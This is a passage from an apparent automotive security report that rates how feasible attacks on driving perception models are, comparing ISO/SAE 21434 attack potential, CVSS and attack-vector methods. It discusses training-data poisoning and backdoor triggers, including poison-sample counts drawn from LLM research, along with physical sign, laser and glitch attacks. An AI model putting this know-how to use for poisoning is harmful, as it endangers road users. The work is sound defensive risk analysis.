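In the experiments by Shuai and colleagues, the trigger was an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet. The poisoned model predicted an empty road, and the planning module then planned a path that kept the car going. The same failure occurred in 12.5% of cases without poisoning. The researchers checked only the planned path and did not have a simulated car drive it. The backdoor that Wang and colleagues built responds to graffiti only when the model also receives its question in another language, so an attacker at the roadside could not trigger it alone.

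Carmakers train on much larger data sets than these, so it matters whether an attack depends on the share of poisoned examples or on their number. In a set of one million images, 0.5% is 5,000 images, but if the number matters, 16 might still be enough. Research on language models supports the view that the number matters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on far more clean text. In *SilentCall* (2026), fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced a working backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) found a similar pattern for models that link images and text, where success rose with the number of poisoned samples and then levelled off.

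The number of poisoned images an attack needs clearly varies between tasks. Parsons and Li kept the size of their training set fixed, as did Shuai and colleagues, so their results can't show which view is right for driving models. If the number of poisoned images matters, rather than their share of the training set, a carmaker gains little protection from collecting more clean data, and an attacker with a single car could record enough poisoned images in an afternoon.

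A small number of poisoned images is also harder to find. Hapuarachchi and colleagues built a detector that identified over 99% of images correctly, but they tested it on a set in which half the images were poisoned. If a detector that is right 99% of the time checked 10,000 images, 50 of them poisoned, it would flag about 50 poisoned images and 100 clean ones, and someone would have to sort them.

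### Who can reach the training data

Many studies assume that the attacker can alter the data. In the threat model of *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), for example, the attacker can change a small share of the images and their labels. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, assume that the attacker has the original training set and knows which model the victim will use.

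*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI about how their organisations handle data. Of these, 71.6% said that outsiders had no access to the training data, and 6.6% said that the data were public. But among those who kept their training data closed, about 17% took more than half of it from public sources, while 47% used no public data. Almost half of all respondents adapted third-party models, which could already contain a backdoor. Only about 25 respondents worked for carmakers or their suppliers, so the survey is weak evidence about the car industry.

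Three ways to poison a carmaker's training set seem plausible. The attacker can add images to a public data set that the carmaker uses, record misleading scenes with their own cars if the carmaker collects recordings from customers, or work for a company that labels the carmaker's images. The following ratings are original to this report and assume an attacker who follows a published poisoning method. They exclude the time the carmaker takes to train and release the model.

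| Route | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Attack potential | Attack vector | CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data set | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High | High | 2.22, medium |
| Own cars, recording for up to 1 month | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 21 | Low | High | 1.62, low |
| Own cars, recording for over 6 months | 19 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 36 | Very low | High | 1.62, low |
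| Insider at a labelling supplier | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 14 | Medium | Low | 1.83, low |

The ratings assume a trigger already found on the road, such as the rider with the yellow helmet or, for a sign classifier, a common sticker. Otherwise somebody has to put the trigger on a sign. *FIGhost* (2025) tested fluorescent-ink triggers on real signs; these triggers let the attacker choose when the attack takes effect. Putting up a finished trigger would change the attack vector, because the path would then include a step at a traffic sign, and such steps are hard to rate with certainty. The attack-potential sums would not change if the total time stays within a month.

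### The public data set

Standard equipment (0) fits because Schröder and Breier used consumer graphics cards, as did Parsons and Li. Expert skills (6) fit an attacker who leaves the labels correct and must use one model to design a trigger that also works on another. The allowance of up to a month (4) is an assumption, because the 17 minutes of computing don't include the time needed to adapt a method and get images into a collection. Allowing a week instead would lower the sum only from 11 to 8, and feasibility would stay high.

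The other two levels are less certain. Public knowledge (0) fits the poisoning method because Parsons and Li needed no access to the victim's model. But an attacker who wants to harm a particular carmaker's cars must know which public data the company uses. If only the company and its partners know this, the information is restricted (3), the sum rises to 14 and feasibility drops to medium. The rating stays at 0 if the attacker poisons a popular data set and doesn't care who uses it.

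An easy window of opportunity (1) fits a collection to which anyone can add images. If only the maintainers can add them, the attacker has to deceive them or break into their systems, and a difficult window (10) would be more appropriate. The sum is then 20, which gives a low feasibility rating. The high rating therefore applies only to an open collection and an attacker with no particular victim in mind, and the high rating that Pavlitska and colleagues gave manipulated uploads is fair only under the same conditions.

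### Recordings from the attacker's own cars

Carmakers can train models on recordings from vehicles in use. Cymotive, a vehicle security company, describes a demonstration vehicle that uploads sensor data to a cloud service for training new models. This vendor demonstration shows how recordings could reach a training set, but it is not evidence of how any carmaker chooses its data.

*Bait and Switch* (2020) examined a version of this attack in a driving simulator. The attacker places billboards near traffic lights so that cars record both together, and a model that keeps learning from these recordings associates the billboards with the state of the lights. When the attacker later changes the arrangement, the model misreads the lights. Accuracy fell to 84% when the attacker had altered the surroundings of three lights, and to 35% with 37 lights. The damage depended on how many places the attacker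 could reach, which none of the rating methods counts directly.

Confidential knowledge (7) is reasonable if the attacker has to know which recordings the company keeps and how it labels them. Parsons and Li argue that companies that collect and label their own data control the labelling tightly, so an attacker can manipulate only the scene itself. An attacker who doesn't need to know how the company selects recordings needs only public knowledge. For a month of recording, the sum then falls from 21 to 14 and feasibility rises from low to medium.

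The window of opportunity is hard to rate because the attacker has unlimited access to their own car but not to the training set, for which the company chooses the recordings. A moderate window (4 points) reflects this limited access. Rating only access to the car would give 0 points and lower the sum from 21 to 17, which is medium feasibility.

The time level depends on how many recordings the company selects. A month is plausible if a few scenes are enough and the company selects them. If it selects only a tiny fraction, the attacker may have to keep recording for more than six months, which raises the sum to 36. One car could supply 16 frames quickly, but supplying 5% of the recordings from a large fleet would be practically impossible. Uncertainty about whether the attack needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of frames therefore affects this route more than the other two.

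### The insider at a labelling supplier

An insider may be able to plant a backdoor without altering any images. In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the attacker only assigns false labels to selected training images. The trained model then gives the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger appears, and some unaltered images can also set off the backdoor.

A proficient attacker (3) can do this with published tools. Choosing the right images might take an expert (6), which would raise the sum from 14 to 17 and leave feasibility at medium. The labelling instructions circulate between the carmaker and the supplier, so they fit restricted information (3) better than confidential information (7). Rating them as confidential would raise the sum from 14 to 18, which is also medium.

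The window is moderate (4) because a labeller sees only assigned images and somebody may review the labels. According to Parsons and Li, review stages exist to catch labels that don't match the image. Without effective review, the window is easy (1), which lowers the sum to 11 and raises feasibility to high. The medium rating is therefore close to the boundary, and a carmaker could find out which rating applies by testing how many false labels its reviewers catch.

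The CVSS score in the table assumes that the insider uses an ordinary account on a computer in the supplier's office, which gives a local vector and low privileges. An administrator's account would count as high privileges and lower E from 1.83 to 0.80, or very low. CVSS rates the attack as harder because fewer people have such rights, but this makes little sense for an insider, since the administrator already has the account and can do more damage than an ordinary labeller.

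If labellers work from home through a website, the attack vector becomes network. The attack-vector rating rises from low to high, and E rises to 2.84, a medium rating. The attack-potential sum stays at 14 because the insider's work is the same in both places.

### Waiting for the next release

A poisoned image does no harm until the carmaker trains a model on it, approves the model and installs it in cars. This can take months, and the attacker can't speed it up. Annex G does not settle whether the delay counts as elapsed time, and the answer changes the rating of every route:

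| Route | Delay not counted | Up to 6 months in total | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data set | 11, high | 24, low | 26, very low |
| Own cars, recording for up to 1 month | 21, low | 34, very low | 36, very low |
| Insider at a labelling supplier | 14, medium | 27, very low | 29, very low |

Elapsed time includes carrying out the attack, so an analyst could argue that it runs until the poisoned model is in a car. But ISO/SAE 21434 treats an attack path as a set of deliberate actions, as *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) explains, and waiting is not an action.

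It is better to leave out the delay, because feasibility is meant to measure effort and the attacker can do other things during those months. Time should count when the attacker has to keep working, as in months of recording with their own cars. It should also count when they copy a model through a service with a daily query limit, because they have to keep sending queries and keep the account open until the end.

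Counting the delay would also give a carmaker that released a new model every eight months a better rating than one that released every three weeks, even if both were equally likely to accept poisoned images. Yet the slower carmaker would probably take longer to replace a poisoned model after discovering it.

The delay still matters to the attacker, who can't tell whether the attack has worked until the new model is in cars and has to start again if it has failed. An analyst with evidence that several attempts are needed should add up the work for all of them. The middle column of the table also gives the sums for a first attacker who needs up to six months to develop a method, if the other levels stay the same.

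### The car, the training system and the data set

Unger and colleagues quote the standard's definition of an item as the components that implement a function at the vehicle level. A sign classifier in the car fits this definition, but a training server or a labelling website does not. An analyst who stops at the item's boundary would see the carmaker install its own approved software and find no attack path. If the attack needs a trigger to be put up, the analyst might rate only that step and get a sum of 1 to 5, as for a finished sticker, even though the trigger does not work until someone has poisoned the model.

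Breier and Hou exclude supply chain tampering from their method for hardware because it involves a different trust boundary, different opportunities for the attacker and different evidence. They add that such threats still belong in the broader TARA wherever the item definition makes them credible. The same approach suits training data. The classifier remains the asset and the harm still happens on the road, but the attack path runs through the training system, which is an external system. This also fits the UNECE regulation's requirement to consider external systems.

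An attack path that includes the training system does not look easy just because the computing takes 17 minutes, since getting access to the data needs higher levels. This holds under both the rule used for the cases here and EVITA's hardest-step rule, which the tool described in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) also follows.

CVSS has a further problem. Its metrics describe access to a vulnerable component, but a poisoning attack passes through several systems before it reaches the road. For the public data set, each of these readings is defensible:

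| System that the metrics describe | Vector and other conditions | E and rating |
|---|---|---|
| Data set website | Network, anyone can contribute without an account | 3.89, high |
| Training system that downloads the data automatically | Network, high complexity | 2.22, medium |
| Training system where an engineer loads the data | Local, high complexity, user interaction | 1.05, very low |
| Classifier in the car, with a trigger on a sign | Local, low complexity | 2.52, medium |

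The third row treats the poisoned data set like a malicious file and counts the engineer's action as user interaction. The difference between the second and third rows therefore depends on whether a person or a script starts the download, which hardly affects the attacker's work.

The training system is the most sensible choice because it accepts false data and turns them into a faulty model. High complexity fits because the attacker does not control whether the carmaker uses the data set or what checks it runs. For recordings from customers' cars, a registered car is similar to an ordinary account, so E drops from 2.22 to 1.62. The attacker's work in front of their own camera is preparation, and the recordings reach the training system over the network.

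### A remote route that is not easy

An attacker who sends recordings over a mobile connection can be anywhere, so the attack-vector method rates this route high. The rating doesn't depend on whether the carmaker uses every recording or one in a million, or whether the attacker needs 16 images or 5,000.

With physical attacks, the method errs in the other direction, as it does for reading a model through an open debug port, which has an attack-potential sum of only 3. The two cases lead to opposite errors in the risk value if the harm is severe:

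| Attack path | Risk by attack potential | Risk by attack vector | Risk by CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical attack with a sum of 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Poisoning through own cars, up to 1 month | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Poisoning through own cars, over 6 months | 2 | 5 | 3 |

No published experiment appears to have poisoned a carmaker's training set through customers' recordings, so it is impossible to say whether a risk value of 3 or 2 is better. The attack may be easier than either value implies if carmakers accept recordings with few checks. But a value of 5 would require evidence that outsiders can easily get poisoned recordings into the training set, and a network connection does not show that they can.

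CVSS does better here than the attack-vector method because its complexity and privileges metrics can reflect some of the obstacles to an attack. It gives the same low feasibility rating to poisoning through the attacker's own cars and poisoning by an insider in the supplier's office. Attack potential rates the insider route as easier, while the attack-vector method rates the cars as easier. A carmaker that followed the attack-vector method would first add checks to recordings from customers and might leave the review of labels until later.

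## The ratings side by side

All three methods can rate 26 cases, each pairing an attacker with an attack on signs, sensors, networks, computers or training data. Their ratings are at least two levels apart in 14 of these cases. Deciding which method is more accurate requires a ranking by difficulty that does not come from the ratings.

### Ordering the attacks by difficulty

The closest thing to an independent ranking is *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024), from the University of California. It surveys 56 research papers from 2017 to 2023 on physical attacks against vehicle perception and sorts the attacks into eight types. It defines risk as the likelihood that somebody will use an attack in real life and lists seven criteria for it: the attacker's knowledge, effectiveness, robustness to changing conditions, deployability,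 stealthiness, the attacker's cost, and whether researchers tested a component, a simulation or a whole vehicle.

So far they have scored only deployability, stealthiness and cost. Each gets 1, 2/3 or 1/3, where 1 favours the attacker most, and the risk score is the product of the three:

| Attack type | Deployability | Stealthiness | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image of an object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
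| Printed patch | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage covering a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped 3D object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Light projection | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Sound | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

Chakraborty and Chen call these values subjective and say that setting them properly would require a user study. The scores cannot be probabilities, because a score of 1 would mean someone is certain to use the attack. Only the order in which they rank the attacks is useful, and that order has two weak points.

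The ranking leaves out effectiveness. Printed patches come second, although published stickers failed in 28 of 30 tests on production cars. The ranking is also older than the infrared film attack, which costs under $50 and takes less than a minute to set up. On the same scale, that attack would get 1 for deployability, 1 for cost and 1/3 or 2/3 for stealthiness, for a score of 0.33 or 0.67 instead of 0.04. The ranking holds up better for lasers. Chakraborty and Chen estimated that a laser set-up would cost about $10,000, not far from the $13,700 for the later lidar device.

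The order used here therefore follows their ranking on cost and ease of deployment, but results on real products take precedence. It uses easy and hard as already defined, with a class in between:

- **Easy:** This class covers a working fake-sign poster. It also covers reading memory through an open debug port and repeating a known voltage glitch, if the model is unencrypted and in a known format.
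- **Intermediate:** The attack is cheap or has partly worked on a product, but something important is missing. Nobody has tried the infrared film on a production car. Thieves have tapped car wiring, but only a simulation has tested the false position data. A remote Bluetooth attack reached a car's steering, but it needed a chain of 11 vulnerabilities. The developers of the fake-sign poster and the infrared film used cheap equipment and did not report how long development took.
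- **Hard:** The lidar laser, the first glitch on Tesla's computer, hiding a sign on most cars, decoding an encrypted model and recovering all of a model's weights belong here. The last two count as hard because nobody has published a complete success.

Eleven cases are untested, including every attack that copies a carmaker's model by querying it or poisons a carmaker's data. These cases can show where the methods disagree, but not which method is right.

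### All the ratings in one table

The ratings are original to this report and use the levels chosen for each attack. Where a level is open to dispute, the main alternative is in parentheses. The ratings are based on a local attack vector for signs and lidar, an infrared film that works in dim light, and a lidar without pulse fingerprinting.

| Attacker and attack | Measured difficulty | Attack potential | CVSS (E) | Attack vector |
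|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Followers** | | | | |
| Fake sign, working poster | Easy | 1–5, high | 2.52, medium | Local, low |
| Unencrypted model, open debug port | Easy | 3, high | 0.91, very low | Physical, very low |
| Unencrypted model, known glitch | Easy | 8, high | 0.52, very low | Physical, very low |
| Infrared film, pattern transfers | Intermediate | 4, high | 2.52, medium | Local, low |
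| Infrared film, scores from own car | Intermediate | 12, high (16, medium) | 0.91, very low | Physical, very low |
| False position data, wiring tap | Intermediate | 12, high (18, medium) | 0.52, very low | Physical, very low |
| Lidar laser | Hard | 21, low (34, very low) | 2.52, medium | Local, low |
| Encrypted model, known glitch | Hard | 27, very low (14, medium) | 0.52, very low | Physical, very low |
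| False position data, packaged Bluetooth attack | Untested | 12, high | 1.18, low | Adjacent, medium |
| Hiding sticker made on a leaked model | Untested | 11, high | 1.44, low | Local, low |
| Querying a cloud service, no account | Untested | 11, high (14, medium) | 3.89, high | Network, high |
| Querying a cloud service, account and daily limit | Untested | 24, low (11, high) | 2.84, medium | Network, high |
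| Querying through the dashboard | Untested | 23, low (10, high) | 2.52, medium | Local, low |
| Querying through a diagnostic interface | Untested | 17, medium | 0.91, very low | Physical, very low |
| Poisoning a public data set | Untested | 11, high (20, low) | 2.22, medium | Network, high |
| Poisoning through own cars, up to 1 month | Untested | 21, low (14, medium) | 1.62, low | Network, high |
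| Poisoning through own cars, over 6 months | Untested | 36, very low | 1.62, low | Network, high |
| Poisoning by a labelling insider | Untested | 14, medium (11, high) | 1.83, low | Local, low |
| **First attackers** | | | | |
| Fake sign, new poster | Intermediate | 24, low (11, high) | 2.52, medium | Local, low |
| Infrared film, new method | Intermediate | 24, low (11, high) | 2.52, medium | Local, low |
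| False position data, new Bluetooth attack | Intermediate | 31, very low (18, medium) | 1.18, low | Adjacent, medium |
| Sticker hiding a sign on most cars | Hard | 31, very low (18, medium) | 1.44, low | Local, low |
| Lidar laser, new device | Hard | 36–38, very low | 2.52, medium | Local, low |
| New glitch on Tesla's computer | Hard | 27, very low | 0.52, very low | Physical, very low |
| All weights through a side channel | Hard | 31, very low | 0.52, very low | Physical, very low |
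| Extracting a model, then making a hiding sticker | Untested | 28, very low (15, medium) | 0.52, very low | Physical, very low |

Each method uses all four levels somewhere in the table, but not equally often:

| Method | High | Medium | Low | Very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack potential | 10 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| CVSS | 1 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Attack vector | 5 | 2 | 10 | 9 |

Among the 15 cases with a measured difficulty, each method uses only three of the four feasibility levels. Attack potential rates none of these cases medium, and the other two methods rate none high, even though three of the attacks are easy.

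### Ties and reversals

The order has 3 easy, 6 intermediate and 6 hard cases. That makes 3 × 6 + 3 × 6 + 6 × 6 = 72 pairs in which one attack is harder than the other. A method gets a pair right if it gives the easier attack the higher feasibility rating. It ties the pair if both ratings are equal and reverses it if the harder attack gets the higher rating. Each cell gives the number of pairs right, tied and reversed:

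| Pairs | Number | Attack potential | CVSS | Attack vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and intermediate | 18 | 9, 9, 0 | 3, 7, 8 | 2, 7, 9 |
| Easy and hard | 18 | 18, 0, 0 | 4, 8, 6 | 3, 9, 6 |
| Intermediate and hard | 36 | 28, 7, 1 | 15, 13, 8 | 15, 15, 6 |
| All | 72 | 55, 16, 1 | 22, 28, 22 | 20, 31, 21 |

For example, CVSS rates the open debug port, an easy attack, very low. It also rates two of the six intermediate attacks very low and the other four higher, so comparing the debug port with those six gives two ties and four reversals.

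Attack potential orders 76% of the pairs correctly. CVSS rates the two attacks equally in 39% of pairs and orders half of the rest correctly, which is no better than chance. The attack-vector method does about the same, with 20 pairs ordered correctly and 21 reversed.

Because this measure of difficulty favours attack potential, money and success rates are fairer tests, but only a few cases have comparable figures. The costs of the infrared film, the glitching tools (about €600) and the lidar device give three pairs of followers to compare. The success rates of the fake-sign poster (97%) and the published hiding stickers (6.67%) give a fourth. Attack potential ranks three of the four pairs correctly and ties one. CVSS ranks two correctly, ties one and reverses one, while the attack-vector method ranks one correctly, ties two and reverses one. Attack potential still does best, but four pairs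 is a small sample, and the hiding sticker was given so many points partly because of the failures on real cars.

Attack potential agrees less well with Chakraborty and Chen's ranking. That ranking puts printed patterns ahead of projected light and lasers, so the fake-sign poster and the hiding sticker should both be rated easier than the infrared film and the lidar laser. With the ratings in the table, attack potential orders one of these four pairs the same way, ties one and reverses two. CVSS ties two and reverses two, and the attack-vector method ties all four. Every reversal involves the hiding sticker, which ranks as easy only because the ranking leaves out whether an attack works.

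### Where the methods differ by two levels or more

Attack potential is on one side of all 14 contradictions. CVSS and the attack-vector method, which share an input, are two levels apart in only two cases, both involving poisoned recordings from the attacker's own cars. Several contradictions have more than one cause. In the next table, each appears under the first cause that applies, from top to bottom:

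| Cause | Attacks | Attack potential | Opposing rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical cap | Open debug port; known glitch on an unencrypted model; infrared film with scores; wiring tap | High | Very low by both other methods |
| Physical cap | Diagnostic interface | Medium | Very low by both other methods |
| Slow or uncertain remote route | Cloud service with daily limit; own cars, up to 1 month | Low | High by attack vector |
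| Slow or uncertain remote route | Own cars, over 6 months | Very low | High by attack vector |
| Undefined vector | Fake-sign poster and infrared film, both by followers | High | Low by attack vector |
| Development cost | Packaged Bluetooth attack; sticker made on a leaked model | High | Low by CVSS, and also by attack vector for the sticker |
| Development cost | New Bluetooth attack | Very low | Medium by attack vector |
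| Development cost | New lidar device | Very low | Medium by CVSS |

The CVSS and attack-vector methods rate every physical attack very low. This cap causes more contradictions than anything else, including four of the five that span three levels. The contradictions over remote routes come from the opposite error, because the attack-vector method automatically rates those attacks high.

If reading an undefined vector differently would bring the ratings closer together, the missing definition is the cause of the gap. If the analyst reads the vector of the poster and the infrared film as adjacent, the attack-vector rating rises to medium, one level below the attack-potential rating. CVSS has similar problems inside the car. ESAcademy's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System CVSS for CAN*, a company guide to version 4.0, warns that the scoring categories do not map cleanly onto the CAN network,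 which leads to inconsistent results.

Development effort explains the remaining four. The Bluetooth attack is the clearest example. The attack-potential method rates its feasibility very low for the first attacker and high for a later attacker with a packaged tool, while CVSS rates it low for both and the attack-vector method rates it medium for both.

Eight of the contradictions concern attacks whose difficulty has been measured. The evidence supports attack potential in four of them, where it gives high feasibility ratings to three easy attacks and a very low rating to the new lidar device, which is a hard attack. The other four attacks are of intermediate difficulty. Attack potential rates the infrared film with scores and the wiring tap high, while the other methods rate them very low, and the correct ratings may well be in between.

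### A risk of 2 or 5

The contradictory ratings for the wiring tap could change a decision. If the false position data could steer the car into oncoming traffic, the impact is severe. The attack potential method rates feasibility high if the window of opportunity is moderate, which gives a risk value of 5. CVSS and the attack-vector method rate feasibility very low, which gives a risk value of 2.

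ISO/SAE 21434 does not set the risk value at which a company must act. Costantino and colleagues think this could lead companies to treat the same risk differently. In Breier and Hou's experience, companies commonly reduce risks of 3 or more. A company with that threshold would have to protect the wiring or authenticate the position messages if it used attack potential. With either of the other methods, it could retain the risk and record its reasons. Rating the window of opportunity as difficult would not change this, because attack potential would still give a medium rating and a risk of 4.

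When the impact is severe, even low feasibility gives a risk of 3, so with this threshold a company can leave the risk untreated only if feasibility is rated very low. CVSS and the attack-vector method give that rating to the same nine cases, so they would lead to the same decision in all 26 if the impact were severe. Their disagreements over remote routes would still affect the order in which the company dealt with the risks.

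Attack potential would lead to a different decision from the other methods in nine cases. Five attacks, none of them hard, would require treatment only under attack potential: the open debug port, the known glitch on an unencrypted model, the infrared film with scores, the wiring tap and the diagnostic interface. Four others would require treatment under the other methods but not under attack potential: the new Bluetooth attack, the sticker hiding a sign, the new lidar device and more than six months of poisoned recordings. Two of these four are hard, one is intermediate and one is untested. Leaving the new Bluetooth attack untreated is risky, because its rating would rise to high as soon as somebody published a working tool.

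### One wide band and one large step

The attack potential method does much worse when the comparison is limited to followers. Ten of the 18 follower cases in the table get a high rating, though their sums range from 3 to 12. Among follower cases with a measured difficulty, the method gives both attacks the same rating in all nine pairs of an easy and an intermediate attack. It rates a poster that has fooled two brands of production car the same as an infrared film that nobody has tried on a production car.

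The sums contain information that the ratings discard. They put seven of those nine pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order. The misordered pair is the known glitch, which scores 8, and the less proven infrared film, which scores 4. The sums don't settle the remaining pair, because the poster's range of 1–5 includes the film's 4. A risk matrix uses only the rating, so a company that relies on the matrix loses this order.

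The 13-point step in elapsed time after the first month causes the opposite problem, because it can skip both the medium and low bands. In eight of the 26 cases, the alternative in parentheses differs only by this step, and the rating moves by two levels. The new fake-sign poster and infrared film, the dashboard, and the cloud service with a daily limit go from high to low. The new Bluetooth attack, the hiding sticker, the encrypted model, and the full chain from extraction to sticker go from medium to very low.

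Most of these attacks have no published development time. The method ranks only one pair of attacks in the wrong order, and that error also depends on this step. It gives the new Bluetooth attack 31 points and the lidar follower 21, although the lidar attack is harder by the measure used here. If the Bluetooth attack took no more than a month to develop, it would score 18 and the two would be in the right order.

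### How much raters disagree

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how closely analysts agree when they rate the same attack by attack potential, so the evidence is indirect. *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* reports that a car supplier found its results inconsistent, but it covers only that company. Benyahya and colleagues found that six of the seven steps they examined in a TARA depend on expert opinion. Breier and Hou acknowledge that other analysts may choose different levels from theirs and leave a study with independent teams for future work.

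The window of opportunity is a particular problem. Breier and Hou report that Kamtam, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *WOLVES* that it does not distinguish remote from physical attacks. Kamtam and colleagues also note that the historical data needed to check expert judgement are not readily available. They estimated the window by simulating a Bluetooth attack on UK motorways, with one attacker and one target.

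There is much better evidence for CVSS. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score common software flaws with version 3.1, which these ratings also use. They concentrated on metrics that should depend little on how a product is installed. Even so, the users often disagreed about the attack vector and user interaction:

| Flaw and metric | Answers | Chance that two users differ |
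|---|---|---|
| Browser flaw triggered by a web page, vector | about 70% network, 30% local | 42% |
| Flaw triggered by opening a PDF file, vector | about 60% local, 40% network | 48% |
| Malicious script stored on a website, user interaction | 58% required, 42% none | 49% |

The last column follows from the answers. For the browser flaw, it is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

Under Annex G, these disagreements would change feasibility ratings. If the browser flaw has low complexity and requires user interaction but no privileges, E is 2.84 with a network vector and 1.83 with a local one. Changing the vector from network to local lowers the CVSS rating from medium to low and the attack-vector rating from high to low. The attack-vector method is more sensitive to this disagreement because it uses only one judgement, so no other factor can offset a mistake.

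Users disagreed about whether simply visiting the page infected with the stored script counted as user interaction. Wunder and colleagues point out that the official examples imply that it does. By analogy, driving past a manipulated traffic sign might count too, contrary to the convention used in these ratings. Professionals are unlikely to agree about road signs, since CVSS has no official guidance on them and professionals disagreed about the web page even with such guidance.

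Individual users were also inconsistent over time. When 59 of them rescored the same flaws nine months later, 68% gave a different severity rating. That figure is for the full CVSS score, which includes damage and scope, so the exploitability part may be more stable. Years of experience with CVSS did not affect users' accuracy, but those who consulted the documentation were more accurate. Over 30% had never consulted it.

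This does not show that attack potential is more consistent than CVSS. Attack potential has more inputs, several of which leave a lot to interpretation, and a comparable study of it might find even more disagreement.

### Other levels and other cases

The most disputed levels are the elapsed time, which affects attack potential, and the vector for signs and lidar, which affects the other two methods. Six of the 15 cases with a measured difficulty have an uncertain elapsed time, and seven involve a sign or a lidar attack with a disputed vector. The next table varies these levels and two other assumptions. Each cell again gives the pairs right, tied and reversed:

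| Assumption | Attack potential | CVSS | Attack vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels in the combined table | 55, 16, 1 | 22, 28, 22 | 20, 31, 21 |
| All six uncertain times up to 1 month | 55, 17, 0 | 22, 28, 22 | 20, 31, 21 |
| All six uncertain times up to 6 months | 57, 15, 0 | 22, 28, 22 | 20, 31, 21 |
| Adjacent vector for signs and lidar | 55, 16, 1 | 22, 28, 22 | 17, 35, 20 |
| Physical vector for signs and lidar | 55, 16, 1 | 6, 63, 3 | 6, 63, 3 |
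| Driving past counts as user interaction | 55, 16, 1 | 22, 34, 16 | 20, 31, 21 |
| Only attacks without a physical vector (19 pairs) | 13, 5, 1 | 5, 12, 2 | 3, 15, 1 |

The six uncertain development times allow 64 combinations. Across all of them, attack potential ranks between 51 and 63 pairs of attacks correctly and reverses at most seven. Its worst case occurs when the intermediate attacks took months to develop and the hard ones took weeks, so setting all the uncertain times the same way misses it. Individual ratings move by two levels, but the method stays well ahead of the others.

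The choice of attack vector matters much more. If an analyst calls the vector physical, CVSS and the attack-vector method rate every measured attack very low except the new Bluetooth one, so they tie 63 of the 72 pairs. Calling the vector adjacent leaves CVSS unchanged and makes the attack-vector method slightly worse.

The choice of cases affects the result most. Seven of the 15 measured cases have a physical vector, and they are involved in 20 of the 22 reversals by CVSS and 20 of the 21 by the attack-vector method. Without them, both methods mostly fail by tying attacks instead of putting them in the wrong order. The methods would be uninformative for a company concerned only with roadside attacks and misleading for one that also assesses hardware and wiring.

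Including more internet attacks would probably improve the two methods' results, because a remote vector and low complexity are most likely to mean an easy attack there. None of the 15 measured cases has a network vector, and the attacks on cloud services and training data that do have one are untested. Published research also favours attacks that worked. Breier and Hou's ten hardware studies have the same problem. All ten were successful, so they can show that a method rates an attack too low but not that it rates one too high. The hiding stickers are the only attack here with a broad, published record of failure on production cars, so there is much less evidence for testing whether ratings are too high than whether they are too low.

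## Proposed changes to the methods, tried on the same attacks

Researchers have proposed fixes for most of the problems with the three methods. Some change one factor, such as elapsed time, while others add something the methods leave out, such as whether a detector notices the attack. The trial ratings here are this report's own unless the text names a published source. They use the same attacks and levels as before.

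### Rating development and repetition separately

Smart card evaluators already rate the first attacker's work separately from the work of a later attacker who repeats the attack. They call the two parts identification and exploitation, following guidance from the Joint Interpretation Library.

The fake-sign poster scores 24 for identification and 1–5 for exploitation. The Bluetooth attack that ends in false position data scores 31 and 12. Showing both scores settles some disagreements, because when one team rates an attack low and another rates it high, they may have had different attackers in mind.

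However, a risk matrix takes only one rating. Adding the two sums, as ENISA's guidance for hardware devices does, would give the poster 25–29 points and a very low feasibility rating, even though anyone with a copy can use it. Annex G's bands are meant for a single sum, so a company that added the two sums would need new bands.

Two numbers may also be too few. Fruböse and Hetzel argue in *The Cost of Repetition* that the cost of an attack rarely stays the same when it is repeated, because tools and experience lower it while detection and lost access raise it. They therefore treat cost and damage as functions of the number of earlier attacks. This matters little for the poster, but an insider who plants false labels may find the second attempt harder if reviewers noticed something during the first. The method requires a cost estimate for every repetition, and hardly any such data exist for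 attacks on machine learning models in vehicles.

### No credit for untested resistance

Breier and Hou have four rules for rating hardware attacks:

- Rate an attacker who repeats a known attack, unless evidence shows that each unit needs fresh preparation.
- Assume the widest access that anyone able to cause the harm could have.
- Give the component no credit for resistance until the required evidence exists.
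- Once it exists, use the levels that the evidence supports.

The evidence required depends on how severe the harm is, whether the attack's result helps against other cars and whether anyone has published a comparable attack. In the strictest case, the team must see test results for hardware that represents the production version. A supplier's description of its countermeasures never counts as evidence. In one of the paper's examples, an attack on a security module scores 27 with a reviewed evaluation and 8 without one, which raises the risk from 2 to 5 when the evaluation is missing.

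The rules work well for an encrypted perception model. An analyst might assume that decoding the model takes months and give the attack a sum of 27, which is a very low rating. Under the no-credit rule, the known glitch gets its default sum of 8, which is a high rating, unless there is evidence that the encryption holds. The high rating is probably too high today, since nobody has published a decoded model, but it means the carmaker has to check a protection that the whole fleet depends on.

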